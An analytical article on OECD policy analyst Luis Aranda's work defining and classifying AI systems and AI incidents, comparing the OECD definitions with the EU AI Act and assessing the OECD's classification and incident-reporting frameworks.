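# Luis Aranda's OECD work on defining and classifying AI and monitoring AI incidents

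## Who Luis Aranda is and what he has worked on at the OECD

Luis Aranda is an artificial intelligence (AI) policy analyst at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental economic organisation based in Paris. He co-wrote the papers in which the OECD defined an "AI incident", roughly an event in which an AI system leads to harm, and set out what an incident report should contain. According to his official OECD biography, he has a bachelor's degree in engineering, a master's in applied mathematics and a PhD in economics. Before joining the OECD in 2017, he worked at Microsoft as a strategist and business program manager, and as an engineer for the food company Grupo Bimbo and for the United Nations.

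His job title varies slightly between sources. He is a "policy analyst" in the biography, but OECD staff listed him as "Senior Economist/Policy Analyst" in the Division on AI and Emerging Digital Technologies in the summary of a March 2025 meeting (OECD, 2025). There is no sign that he has changed posts in 2026. He was still in the same division in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press article about a paper he had just co-written.

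### How an OECD paper on AI comes about

The OECD is an organisation of governments, and Aranda works in its secretariat, the permanent staff that researches and drafts its papers. Expert groups of officials, company employees, academics and people from civil society advise the staff. Delegates from national governments then comment on the drafts in a working party, and a higher body of government representatives approves the text. The approved text is not binding, so a country can copy the wording into its own law, adapt it or ignore it.

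*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) describes each stage of its own drafting. Work began with informal workshops between July and October 2022. In November 2022 the secretariat took a concept note to the delegates' forum, the Working Party on AI Governance. The Expert Group on AI Incidents, which the OECD formalised in January 2023, discussed the drafts at six meetings, and the working party did so at five. The Digital Policy Committee approved the paper in writing on 14 March 2024. Over some twenty months of discussion, the definition in this roughly twenty-page paper grew from two headings of harm to four. Because the drafts went through so many rounds of discussion, nobody can safely attribute a particular clause to Aranda.

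At the March 2025 meeting of a different body, the Expert Group on AI Futures, Aranda welcomed the participants and made brief remarks. The three co-chairs, computer scientist Stuart Russell, Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein of the German chancellery, then led the discussion. They proposed describing four possible levels of future AI capability, from a plateau to a transformative advance. Several experts objected that this was too linear and left out geopolitics, governance and how widely people adopt the technology. Others wanted a narrow scope, because scenarios with too many variables are hard to compare. Experts also questioned the target year of 2035, since advances could come much faster, and the group agreed to look at several dates, such as 2027 and 2030. Most of these objections are unattributed because the meeting was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants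 use what they hear but not reveal who said it.

All this work is based on the OECD AI Principles, a Recommendation that the OECD Council adopted in 2019 and has since revised. Five of the ten principles concern AI itself: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency and explainability, robustness and safety, and accountability. The other five are recommendations to governments on research funding, digital infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international co-operation. OECD/CAF's *The Strategic and Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2022) describes the Principles as the first intergovernmental standards on AI and reports that 46 countries had committed to them. The G20 drew on the Principles for its own in June 2019.

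In an undated interview, the news outlet PYMNTS introduced Aranda as a member of the team that produced the OECD AI Principles, but did not specify what he contributed. He said in the interview, "We don't have an OECD police in charge of enforcing their implementation," and called the Principles a common aspiration of the countries that sign up.

The OECD opened the OECD.AI Policy Observatory in February 2020 to help countries act on the Principles. This public website combines a database of national AI policies with statistics, a blog and the output of the expert groups. Aranda told PYMNTS that the database held more than 700 policies from 60 countries and the European Union, and recommended it for comparing countries. In July 2025, he and his colleague Eunseo Dana Choi used the OECD blog to introduce the Policy Navigator, a tool for tracking and submitting such policies.

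The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) also matters for the credits. Canada and France launched it in August 2019, and the OECD took on its secretariat the following year, according to ActuIA, an AI news site. GPAI and the AI work of the OECD's members have since merged into what the OECD calls an integrated partnership under the GPAI name. The merged body issues advice, as the OECD did before. For instance, Digital Watch's *OECD launches AI Policy Toolkit for governments* describes a GPAI guide that lets governments choose and adapt policies.

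### What the credits establish

The OECD usually lists itself as the author of its publications, so a library catalogue won't reliably show what Aranda has written. Personal names appear in the forewords and acknowledgements.

He is a named writer of three papers on AI incidents. The earliest, *Stocktaking for the development of an AI incident definition* (2023), surveys how existing standards and laws define incidents and harm. Karine Perset, Aranda, Orsolya Dobe and Valéria Silva wrote it, and according to the acknowledgements Aranda and Dobe led the drafting. Perset and Aranda are the only named writers of the 2024 definitions paper, but they thank Kevin Paeth of UL Research Institutes for initial research and drafting. They wrote the third paper, *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025), with Bénédicte Rispal, and GPAI approved it on 13 December 2024. Audrey Plonk,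 a senior OECD official, supervised all three.

Perset is named first each time, but she was not one of the two drafting leads in 2023, so the order of names is weak evidence of who did what. Many other people also contributed, including the expert group's co-chairs, who came from the European Commission, the US government and the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia. One of the advisers was Sean McGregor of the Responsible AI Collaborative, the organisation behind the AI Incident Database, an older collection of such cases.

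Aranda had a smaller part in the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems. Perset led the work, and OECD (2022) credits ten people, including Aranda, with researching and drafting "key sections". The others include Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic and Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University, both co-chairs of the expert group. The acknowledgements do not specify who worked on which sections. More than 60 experts took part, and the staff made significant revisions after a public consultation in June 2021.

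The public record does not establish that Aranda had any role in two other pieces of OECD work. The first is *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), an analysis of news coverage. Its web page names no individuals, and the catalogue EconPapers lists only the OECD as author. This is weak evidence either way, since the recommended citation for the 2025 reporting framework, which Aranda certainly co-wrote, also lists only the OECD. The second is the OECD's 2023 definition of an AI system. The explanatory memorandum on it has no named author, Aranda's biography does not mention the definition, and there is no other evidence that he helped write it.

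He has worked from that definition since. He and Kasumi Sugimoto prepared *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a 34-page OECD paper published on 13 February 2026, about AI that pursues goals with little supervision. They collected the features that existing definitions of agentic AI mention most often and matched them to the elements of the OECD definition.

### Live data on AI jobs and skills

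Aranda has also worked on the Observatory's statistics. The OECD lists a four-minute video under his name, dated 12 February 2021, about its live data on AI jobs and skills, which were new that month. At the launch session, called *Data highlight*, OECD staff presented indicators of the demand for AI jobs and skills by country, the spread of AI skills, the movement of people with those skills between countries, the place of women in AI research, and AI software development skills. Speakers from LinkedIn, the code-hosting site GitHub and the scientific publisher Elsevier took part.

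The demand figures come from job advertisements. *Adzuna data*, an OECD note on method, explains that the Observatory processes around 125,000 vacancies a week from Adzuna, a site that indexes job postings, to estimate demand for AI skills in 16 countries. The most important caveat, also in the note, is that postings show "residual" rather than absolute demand, because they count only the people employers are still looking for. If companies in one country have already hired all the AI engineers they want, that country will have few postings and will appear to have little demand for AI skills.

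The data are also limited in coverage. Brazil is the only Latin American country among the 16, and China and Japan are not included. Adzuna covers only jobs that employers advertise online, so its data omit hiring through personal contacts or within a company.

LinkedIn's data describe the same labour market from the workers' side, covering skills, hiring and career changes, but they omit people without a LinkedIn profile. The OECD announced more specific definitions of AI occupations with the 2023 data, so readers comparing figures from before and after should check that both use the same definition. These limits make the indicators more useful for spotting a trend within a country than for ranking countries. The video is good evidence that Aranda helped explain the data to the public, but it does not establish who designed the indicators.

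### AI in Latin American governments

Aranda had a small role in the OECD's study of public-sector AI in Latin America and the Caribbean. The acknowledgements list him among the colleagues who reviewed and commented on it. The OECD produced the study with CAF, the region's development bank, and Berryhill and Zapata drafted it in the Directorate for Public Governance, a different part of the OECD from Aranda's. The study is still useful as a test of what happens to the AI Principles after governments sign them.

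From the summer of 2020, the OECD and CAF interviewed senior officials, surveyed the agency in charge of digital government in each country and did their own research. Seven countries had a national AI strategy or were developing one: Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay. All of these except Uruguay had adhered to the Principles, as had Costa Rica, and the seven adherents had about 85% of the population of the countries under review. All seven strategies addressed the public sector and contained specific actions, and most had measurable goals. But the majority lacked time frames, funding mechanisms and ways to monitor progress.

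OECD/CAF sorted 17 countries by their capacity to use AI in government:

| Assessment in 2022 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Regional leaders | Colombia, Uruguay |
| Leadership on several issues, less mature | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Peru |
| Solid commitment, with gaps | Costa Rica, Mexico |
| Initial capacity | Barbados, Panama and, slightly behind, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay |
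| Significant effort required | Bolivia, Trinidad and Tobago, Venezuela |

In some countries, adherence to the Principles did not match capacity. Uruguay was one of the two leaders, although it had not adhered. Mexico had adhered and had published the region's first AI strategy, but the OECD and CAF found its priorities unclear. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit what Aranda told PYMNTS about a standard that nobody enforces.

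The table is best read with caution. The OECD and CAF did not intend their comparisons as a ranking, and the information is now almost five years old. Much of it came from the governments themselves, which also had two rounds to review the findings. The report closes with 13 recommendations, including a joint regional strategy, more attention to carrying out existing plans, and national ethical frameworks that put the Principles into practice.

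### Views in his own name

Aranda's own opinions are hard to separate from the OECD's, partly because he mostly says "we" in interviews. His remarks on transparency in the PYMNTS interview come closest to a personal interpretation. Businesses worry that transparency means publishing source code or opening their data to auditors. Aranda answered that the OECD means something as simple as disclosing where AI is in use, and that transparency can also mean helping people understand how a system is trained and operates. He called this "a fine balance". Under the OECD's transparency principle, people should also be able to challenge outcomes, but he did not discuss this in the published interview.

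He also argued that top-down regulation needs to be complemented by practical tools that companies can use to check their own systems. The OECD was building a catalogue of such tools at the time, so this view too was close to the organisation's own position.

He has also spoken about incidents, for example at a 2024 conference on AI governance. The *Luis Aranda* page of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists his topic as how AI systems cause harm and how to respond. On the OECD blog, he and Perset argued in May 2024 that definitions of incidents and hazards should capture all aspects of harm. In March 2025, with Rispal and John Leo Tarver, they added that understanding where incidents come from improves the chance of an effective response. The blog's posts carry a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' alone.

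Aranda takes a more definite position in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, a March 2026 OECD post he wrote with Sugimoto, Rossi and two other co-authors. The post distinguishes an "AI agent" from "agentic AI". An agent perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy, using tools as needed. Agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that divide up a task and pursue complex goals over a long period with minimal supervision. Aranda and his co-authors also warn against confusing adoption with maturity. Nearly half of the respondents to a survey by Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, used AI agents or planned to, but developers still saw room for improvement in security, privacy and accuracy.

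At the March 2025 expert meeting, one participant doubted that "agentic AI" is a coherent category, because engineers build these systems in such different ways. The post avoids this problem by describing what the systems do rather than how they work inside. Its definition doesn't clearly cover a single agent that works alone for days, which has the long duration and light supervision of agentic AI but involves no co-ordination. The word "generally" in the definition leaves some room for such a case, but a regulator deciding one would probably want something more definite.

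## What counts as an AI system, and how systems are classified

The OECD's papers on agents and on incidents both build on its definition of an "AI system". Software that falls outside that definition cannot cause an AI incident, however serious the harm. The OECD put its first definition into the AI Principles in 2019, and member countries approved a new one in November 2023. An explanatory memorandum, OECD (2024), followed in March 2024.

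### What changed in 2023

Both versions describe a machine-based system whose outputs influence an environment. Most of the other wording changed:

| 2019 | 2023 | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "human-defined objectives" | "explicit or implicit objectives" | Some systems learn objectives that nobody programmed |
| Makes predictions, recommendations or decisions | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Input, including rules and data, has an important role |
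| Does not mention content | Adds "content" to the outputs | Generative AI clearly falls under the Principles |
| "real or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" | Virtual environments are real too |
| "varying levels of autonomy" | "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | Some systems keep changing in use |

In a blog post, the OECD said it had updated its definition partly to match the rules that the European Union, Japan and others were then preparing.

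The words "human-defined" fit a chess program well but ChatGPT badly. Nobody wrote ChatGPT's objectives into its code. It acquired them partly by imitating human text and partly from people's feedback on its answers. The memorandum describes four kinds of objective, which OECD's *What is AI?* summarises and which can overlap:

- The developer encodes the objective directly, for instance as a function for the system to maximise.
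- The objective is implicit in rules. "If the traffic light is red, stop" serves to prevent accidents, but that purpose appears nowhere in the system.
- The objective is implicit in training data, as in a language model. The engineers may not know what objectives the data contain.
- Nobody fully knows the objective in advance. A recommender system, for example, gradually works out what a user likes.

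The OECD still holds that every objective traces back to a human who started developing the system. Dropping "human-defined" from the definition therefore widens the range of objectives that count, without implying that machines have purposes of their own.

"Content" is technically redundant, since the OECD regards text and images as a subset of the other outputs, which are predictions, recommendations and decisions. The memorandum illustrates these three with a driver-assistance system, which might predict that some pixels in its camera image are a pedestrian, recommend braking, or decide to brake. The three outputs differ in how much the system leaves to the driver.

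The hardest word to interpret is "infers". In the blog post, the OECD explained it as computing an output from an input, as when a neural network takes in the pixels of a photograph and returns a label. In the memorandum, it extended the term to the building phase, when developers or algorithms derive a model from data or other input. The first meaning covers a great deal of ordinary software. The second is narrower, but the OECD wrote in the memorandum that inference "also" refers to building, so it's unclear whether a system must meet both.

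A system doesn't have to be adaptive to count as AI, because the definition says only that systems "vary" in adaptiveness. The OECD included adaptiveness partly because it complicates regulation. For example, if a speech recogniser keeps adjusting to its user's voice, a safety check at launch doesn't cover later versions.

### Four test cases

A large language model clearly meets the definition on either reading of "infers". It takes a prompt as input and produces content as output, its objectives are implicit in its training data, and its developers derived it from data.

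A system that follows a hand-written rule is harder to classify. The OECD uses "If the light is red, stop" as an example of an implicit objective in a driving system, and it counts systems built on human knowledge as AI. But its examples of systems built on human knowledge do some reasoning. Engineers gave the chess computer Deep Blue the rules of the game, and it found good moves by working through possible continuations. A controller with one rule only carries it out. The definition sets no minimum amount of reasoning, so someone has to judge whether such a controller counts as AI.

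A linear regression fits a line to past data and uses it to predict new values. Because this derives a model from data, the natural reading of the OECD definition includes it. The OECD intended the definition to cover systems ranging from simple to complex.

An ordinary spreadsheet that adds up a column derives no model and does nothing that resembles reasoning. But it takes input and produces totals that influence decisions, so only a fairly strict reading of "infers" excludes it from the definition. If its owner uses it to fit a regression, the previous case applies.

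### The same words in EU law

The EU's AI Act uses almost the same definition, and its version has applied since February 2025. One difference is that the Act includes the phrase "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", which the OECD had dropped because readers might think it meant that a single system's autonomy goes up and down.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide the EU AI Act's definition into seven elements. A system must have some autonomy, but one that produces its own output from manually entered data has enough. It doesn't have to be adaptive, but it must be able to infer. Recital 12 of the Act, an explanatory passage, excludes software that only executes rules written by people. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

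| Case | OECD definition | Commission's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Large language model | Included | Included |
| Single hand-written rule | A matter of judgement | Excluded |
| Linear regression | Included on the natural reading | Disputed |
| Ordinary spreadsheet | Probably excluded | Excluded, unless it has AI functions |
| Chess program that searches ahead | Included, as with Deep Blue | Excluded as a "classical heuristic" |

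The chess row is hard to reconcile with the Commission's inclusion of search methods among the AI techniques elsewhere in the guidelines. Its category of "logic- and knowledge-based approaches" has a similar problem because, as the law firm Linklaters pointed out in *EU – Guidance on "AI systems"*, all computer programs use logic.

The dispute over regression matters in practice because banks often use logistic regression to score loan applicants, and the Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use. The Commission excludes systems that improve or speed up "traditional" optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression", reasoning that they can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing. Under recital 12, however, the capacity to infer itself goes beyond basic data processing.

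The Irish Council for Civil Liberties criticised this passage in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It argued that the exclusion covers regression only as an aid to optimisation, so a regression that helps decide who gets public benefits is still an AI system. It also objected to the Commission's suggestion that long-established use indicates basic data processing. That objection seems right, because the age of a method has no bearing on whether it infers. The Commission kept the passage in the July 2025 version.

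In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin (2026) graded systems by how much the data shape them. At level 0, people fix everything. At level 1, data only set the numbers in a fixed formula, as in plain regression. At level 2, data select among options that people listed in advance, and at level 3, data determine the structure itself, as in a decision tree. At level 4, systems such as language models also learn how to represent the input.

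The study then built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. For the first, an algorithm chose the bands for income and other variables, which put the scorecard at level 3. For the second, people chose the bands and a regression set the points, which put it at level 1. The two were almost equally good at separating people who later defaulted from those who didn't, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

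If regression is outside the Act, the first scorecard is an AI system and the second may not be. A bank could then avoid the high-risk rules by having its staff set the income bands, with hardly any change in how well the scorecard works. Poretschkin leaves open where the legal threshold lies, but the example is a good argument against placing it between these two scorecards.

### Is the definition too broad?

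The OECD's definition can be criticised as too broad. If a line of best fit counts as an AI system, a law that borrows the definition could burden a lot of ordinary software. The OECD accepts that there is "no clear red line" between AI and other software. In the memorandum, it responds that users may need to add criteria to narrow the definition for a particular context, and that a simple system can still do harm.

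This is a reasonable answer for a non-binding standard, and the AI Act partly works this way. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems will face no obligations under the Act, because obligations depend mainly on how risky the use is. But the OECD wanted a shared definition so that rules would work across borders, and much of that benefit is lost if each country narrows the definition differently.

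The distinction between a "model" and a "system" is also unclear. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and screened 896 academic papers. They found that most definitions in regulations and standards descend from the OECD's, and that successive OECD texts had made the ambiguities worse. In 2019 the OECD treated a model as a representation of the system's surroundings, which the system consulted before acting. In 2022 it merged this representation with the logic that turns inputs into outputs. In the 2024 memorandum, Sun and colleagues found five conflicting senses of "model": a component of a system, a representation, an input-output function, a picture of how the environment changes, and a policy for choosing actions.

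Five may be a harsh count, since a policy for choosing actions is one kind of input-output function. But there is a real conflict between a model that informs a decision and a model that makes it, and it matters in the EU because the AI Act gives model providers and system providers different duties.

Sun and colleagues give the example of Italy, whose data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023, partly over the personal data used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but the data may have remained in the model. They propose defining a model as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface. The OECD acknowledges in the memorandum that people interpret "model" differently, and it deliberately leaves liability to national law. This is a fair defence of the OECD, but it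 doesn't help a court applying a law that carries over the ambiguity.

### The 2022 classification framework

A recipe chatbot and a tool that screens loan applicants are both AI systems, but few governments would want to treat them alike. The OECD's classification framework, which predates the 2023 definition and uses the older one, is a way of describing such differences. It has 37 criteria in five dimensions:

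| Dimension | Criteria | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | 6 | Users, people affected, ability to opt out, effects on rights, well-being and jobs |
| Economic Context | 6 | Sector, business function and model, critical services, breadth of use, maturity |
| Data & Input | 9 | Where the data come from, who has rights to them, their structure and quality |
| AI Model | 11 | Type of model, how developers built it, whether it changes in use, whether people can understand it |
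| Task & Output | 5 | Tasks, combinations of tasks, autonomy, application area, evaluation methods |

The OECD marked 13 of the criteria as ones for which objective and consistent information may be hard to find.

It also distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field", where the system is in use. All five dimensions apply in the field, but only the last three apply in the lab. For example, a developer can describe a scoring model's training data before a bank buys the model, but whether applicants can opt out depends on the bank. A system's classification can also change as the system spreads or takes in new data.

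Credit scoring is one of the framework's worked examples. Under People & Planet, the user is a bank employee with no training in the system, and the people affected are consumers, who cannot opt out. The score may affect their property, economic rights and right to equal treatment. Under Economic Context, the system operates for profit in the financial sector, is mature and widely used, and supports an essential service.

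The Data & Input entries include rules from experts, details from the applicant and observed payment histories. Some of the data never change, some change occasionally and some arrive in real time. The data identify individuals, and their quality is "unknown". The AI Model is proprietary, combines human rules with patterns learned from data, and evolves during use. Under Task & Output, the system forecasts and reasons with low autonomy, meaning it acts only if a human agrees.

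Reading the dimensions together shows that personal data of unknown quality feed a decision about an essential service, and that the person concerned cannot opt out. A description of the model alone would leave out most of this.

The example also has some odd answers. The application area is "human language technologies", although the system works on structured financial records and the framework has a category for automation with structured data. The answer to whether there is one model or several is "Yes", which leaves the number unclear. If the framework's own experts produced these answers, other users will probably struggle with some of the questions too.

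### How consistently people apply it

Two tests support this. In the first, Aiken (2021) tested four frameworks with more than 360 people, who completed over 1,800 classifications, and reported the results in *Classifying AI Systems*. One framework was an early version of the OECD's, with nine dimensions. Aiken works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and also helped draft the OECD framework, so the test was not fully independent. Aranda was among the OECD staff thanked for guidance in CSET's online version of the paper.

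In the tests reported in OECD's *Testing frameworks for the classification of AI systems*, a classification passed if at least 65% of respondents gave the same answer and it matched an expert's. The early version of the OECD framework was one of the two best performers. Both had more than double the pass rate of the worst, a simpler framework that respondents used without a summary of its categories. Respondents were better at judging a system's impact than its autonomy, and better at describing its context than its technical features.

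The second test was an online survey during the OECD's public consultation in June 2021. The OECD received over 850 responses, but only 151 contained a complete classification of one of its seven example systems. Average agreement ranged from 52% on whether the data were good enough to 85% on whether personal data were identifiable. On a question with two possible answers, the most common one always gets at least half, so 70% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Some samples were also tiny, with only seven people classifying a system that spots icebergs in satellite images. The survey measured whether people agreed with each other, not whether their classifications were correct.

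Where criteria proved unreliable, the OECD reworded questions and marked some as hard to answer. It did not mark autonomy, although agreement on it averaged only 56%, close to the bottom of the list. This is a serious weakness, because autonomy is one of the first things a regulator would want to know. Better labels might help, since Aiken's test gave some evidence that people classified autonomy more consistently when the options were "action", "decision" and "perception" instead of "high", "medium" and "low".

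### Why there is no risk score

The OECD framework does not combine the 37 answers into a score. Canada's government, as Aiken notes, already had a questionnaire that calculates an impact level for automated decision systems, but the OECD left risk assessment to later work. One reason is that the framework does not cover how an organisation governs its system or what it does to reduce harm. Two banks could give identical answers about their scoring systems even if only one tests for discrimination, and a score based on those answers would be the same for both.

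Combining the criteria is also difficult because they can depend on each other. People often can't opt out of a system used in an essential service, so adding points for both criteria could count much the same problem twice. The OECD did say that a risk level typically depends on how serious and likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, and whether they can avoid the system. The framework provides some of that information and leaves its users to decide how to weigh it.

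### General-purpose models and agents

General-purpose models are hard to classify because they have no single sector or task. The OECD classified one use of GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI: creative writing. It still listed the business function as "Any" and marked job displacement and evaluation methods "TBD". A medical adviser built on the same model would need different answers in several of the framework's dimensions.

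This approach is workable for a hospital buying a particular product, but much less so for a regulator interested in the model itself, whose flaws could appear in every product built on it. The OECD suggested that three criteria could together indicate how general a system is: the scale of its data, how far others can customise the model, and whether it combines tasks. All three are among the 13 criteria for which reliable information may be missing.

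Agents readily fit the definition of an AI system, as Aranda and Sugimoto's comparison of the two suggests, but they fit the framework less well. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which draws on the technical documentation of six AI developers, proposes defining an agentic system partly by its access to tools, external systems and other agents. None of the framework's 37 criteria records which tools a system can use or what it has permission to change.

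The framework's four levels of autonomy range from a system that cannot act on its own output to one that acts without human involvement. An agent may search files freely but need approval before it sends an email, so it has two levels within one task. Someone classifying the agent could record the higher level or classify each action separately, but the framework has no rule for choosing between these options.

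The OECD foresaw part of this problem in 2022, when it described composite AI as a network of agents and warned that such networks are hard to anticipate and test, even where a developer can plan and test a single hybrid system. But its only criterion for composite AI is whether the system combines several tasks and actions, so a robot vacuum cleaner and a team of software agents could both meet it.

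## What counts as an AI incident, and what a report should contain

The classification framework describes AI systems whether or not anything goes wrong with them, so the OECD needed separate terms for failures. Its staff began by looking at how other fields describe them. In their 2023 stocktaking, Perset and colleagues compared over 30 standards, laws and other frameworks. Nearly all of them start from actual or potential harm, but they use the same words differently. In civil aviation, an "incident" is less serious than an "accident" and includes events that could have affected safety but didn't. On the international nuclear scale, events up to level 3 are "incidents" and those from level 4 are "accidents". Cybersecurity specialists prefer "incident" because "accident" suggests nobody meant any harm.

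The OECD defines an AI incident as an event that has caused harm, and an AI hazard as one that could have caused harm but did not. This meaning of "incident" is narrower than the one many engineers use, since in technical standards an incident need not cause harm.

### The five definitions

Perset and Aranda define five terms, each covering an "event, circumstance or series of events" involving the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems.

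| Term | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to an AI incident |
| Serious AI hazard | The event could plausibly lead to a serious AI incident or a disaster |
| AI incident | The event directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm |
| Serious AI incident | The event leads to a death, or to a serious form of one of the four harms |
| AI disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope |

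The four kinds of harm are broader than they first look:

- Injury or harm to health, including mental health.
- Disruption of critical infrastructure, which in some countries includes elections and the financial system.
- Violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation belong here.
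- Harm to property, communities or the environment. An organisation's financial losses and damaged reputation count as harm to property.

For Perset and Aranda, misuse also counts, whether intentional or not, and so does use outside a system's purpose. Harm can occur before a system is on the market, for instance if a developer infringes copyright by training a model on proprietary material. Several small incidents can add up to a serious one, which is why the definitions include a "series of events".

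Near misses count as hazards. The experts originally gave them a separate tier, between hazards and incidents, but dropped it because they saw no objective way to decide when a hazard had come close to causing harm. The drawback is that a car that stops just short of a pedestrian is now in the same category as a badly chosen set of training data. The harm taxonomy from Georgetown's CSET, which the stocktaking describes, instead grades near harm alongside actual harm, so almost killing a few people is as "severe" as killing them. That would suit an accident investigator better, but it would make actual injuries harder to count.

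The OECD left each country to define "serious". The stocktaking explains that the term is hard to define because verbal scales are vague and numerical scales need arbitrary thresholds that may not suit every country.

### Two loose phrases

The phrase "indirectly leads to" is the first weak point in the definitions. In the 2025 reporting framework, Perset and colleagues list six links between a system and an incident. Three are direct: the system is the main cause, it contributes, or it fails to act when it should. The other three are indirect: people misuse the system or rely on it too much, somebody makes a mistake in building or operating it, or it works as intended but breaks the law.

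The list is useful for sorting cases, but it contains no test of causation. One of its examples is a fraud detector that misses suspicious transactions, and someone loses money. The detector caused the loss if we compare it with one that works, but not if we compare it with having no detector, because the thief would have taken the money anyway. The OECD calls the link direct, which implies a comparison with a working detector, but it doesn't state this as a rule.

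The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts a malfunction as causing a harm if the harm would not have happened without it, or probably would not have. That settles the case of the fraud detector, since removing the malfunction leaves a working one. It doesn't settle how long the chain of events can be. If an applicant falls ill after their business fails because a scoring system wrongly rejected their loan, the illness may still count as caused by the malfunction. The Commission does limit the rule to intended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse, a limit the OECD definition lacks.

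"Could plausibly lead to" is looser still, because the OECD attaches no probability to it. The stocktaking's examples of possible hazards include poor training data and a system's ability to make inferences without human review. On that reading, a large share of the automated systems now in use are hazards, and a count of hazards would mean very little. The definition's requirement of an event or circumstance does little to narrow this, since a circumstance can last for years.

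In 2023, the OECD's staff suggested reserving the term "serious hazard" for a high probability of a serious incident. The 2024 definition drops probability and depends only on how bad the harm could be. A hazard that is unlikely to kill anyone but plausibly could is therefore serious, while one that is almost certain to cause a minor injury is not. This fits poorly with the account of risk in both papers, which combines probability and severity. A regulator would need to know both the probability and the severity of harm to decide which reports to read first.

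### The EU's version of a serious incident

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" but has no category for hazards. Its definition closely resembles the OECD's because Perset and Aranda aligned theirs with the draft Act.

| | OECD | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Development, use or malfunction of an AI system | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system |
| Health | Death, or serious harm to a person or group | Death, or serious harm to a person |
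| Critical infrastructure | Serious and irreversible disruption | Serious and irreversible disruption |
| Rights | Serious violation of human rights, or serious breach of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights | Infringement of EU law meant to protect fundamental rights |
| Other harm | Serious harm to property, communities or the environment | Serious harm to property or the environment |

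As worded, the EU entry in the rights row is stricter, because the infringement needn't be serious. However, the Commission says providers should report only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. That is hard to reconcile with one of its own examples of indirect causation, in which a credit-scoring system leads to a single person being refused a loan.

"Irreversible" is a demanding condition in both texts. If an AI system shut down a power grid for a week and engineers then fully restored it, the outage would probably not count under the infrastructure heading, although any deaths it caused would count under health. The final EU Act also excludes near misses, although the Commission's original proposal covered events that "might have led" to serious harm.

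The definition is already in force, and the European Union left it unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026. The duty to report mostly does not apply yet. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, it applies from 2 December 2027 to providers of systems for listed high-risk uses, such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives 2 August 2026 for the same article. The dates probably differ because the amendment postponed the rules on which systems are high-risk, and the reporting article covers few systems until those rules apply.

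Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The amendment did not postpone the obligations on general-purpose models, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide.

### How the OECD chose 29 criteria

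Countries that share a definition can agree on what counts as an incident, but to compare incidents they also need to record the same facts about each one. For their 2025 framework, Perset and colleagues compiled 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's classification framework, the AI Incident Database, the OECD's portal on product recalls, and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor (AIM), which collects cases from the news.

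They kept 10 "recurrent" criteria, which appear in at least three of the four sources, and added 19 "complementary" ones that they considered essential for understanding an incident. Three of the four sources are the OECD's own, so a criterion could qualify as recurrent without appearing in the only outside source.

| Dimension | Candidates | Kept | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Title, date, country |
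| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Severity, type of harm |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Who was affected |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Industry, breadth of deployment |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Link to the training data |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Link to the model, or to several interacting systems |
| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Task, highest level of autonomy |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Action taken, steps to reproduce the incident |

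The heaviest cuts fell on technical detail. That makes sense for a form that anyone may fill in, since a person harmed by a system rarely knows how its developer trained it. Seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory:

1. Title
2. Description of the incident
3. How the AI system relates to the incident
4. Information about the submitter
5. Supporting material
6. Severity
7. Type of harm

The date, the country, the name and version of the system, and the organisation that developed or deployed it are optional. The case for this is that requiring them would exclude people who don't know every detail. Someone rejected by an automated job application filter, for example, may not know which company made it.

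Still, leaving the date, system name and country optional has serious drawbacks. Without a date and a system name, an analyst may not notice that two reports describe the same event, or that one product has failed in five countries. Without a country, nobody knows which authority should receive the report. Submitters can put these facts in the description, but someone then has to extract them. The OECD could have made the fields mandatory and accepted "unknown" as an answer, which would add very little work for victims.

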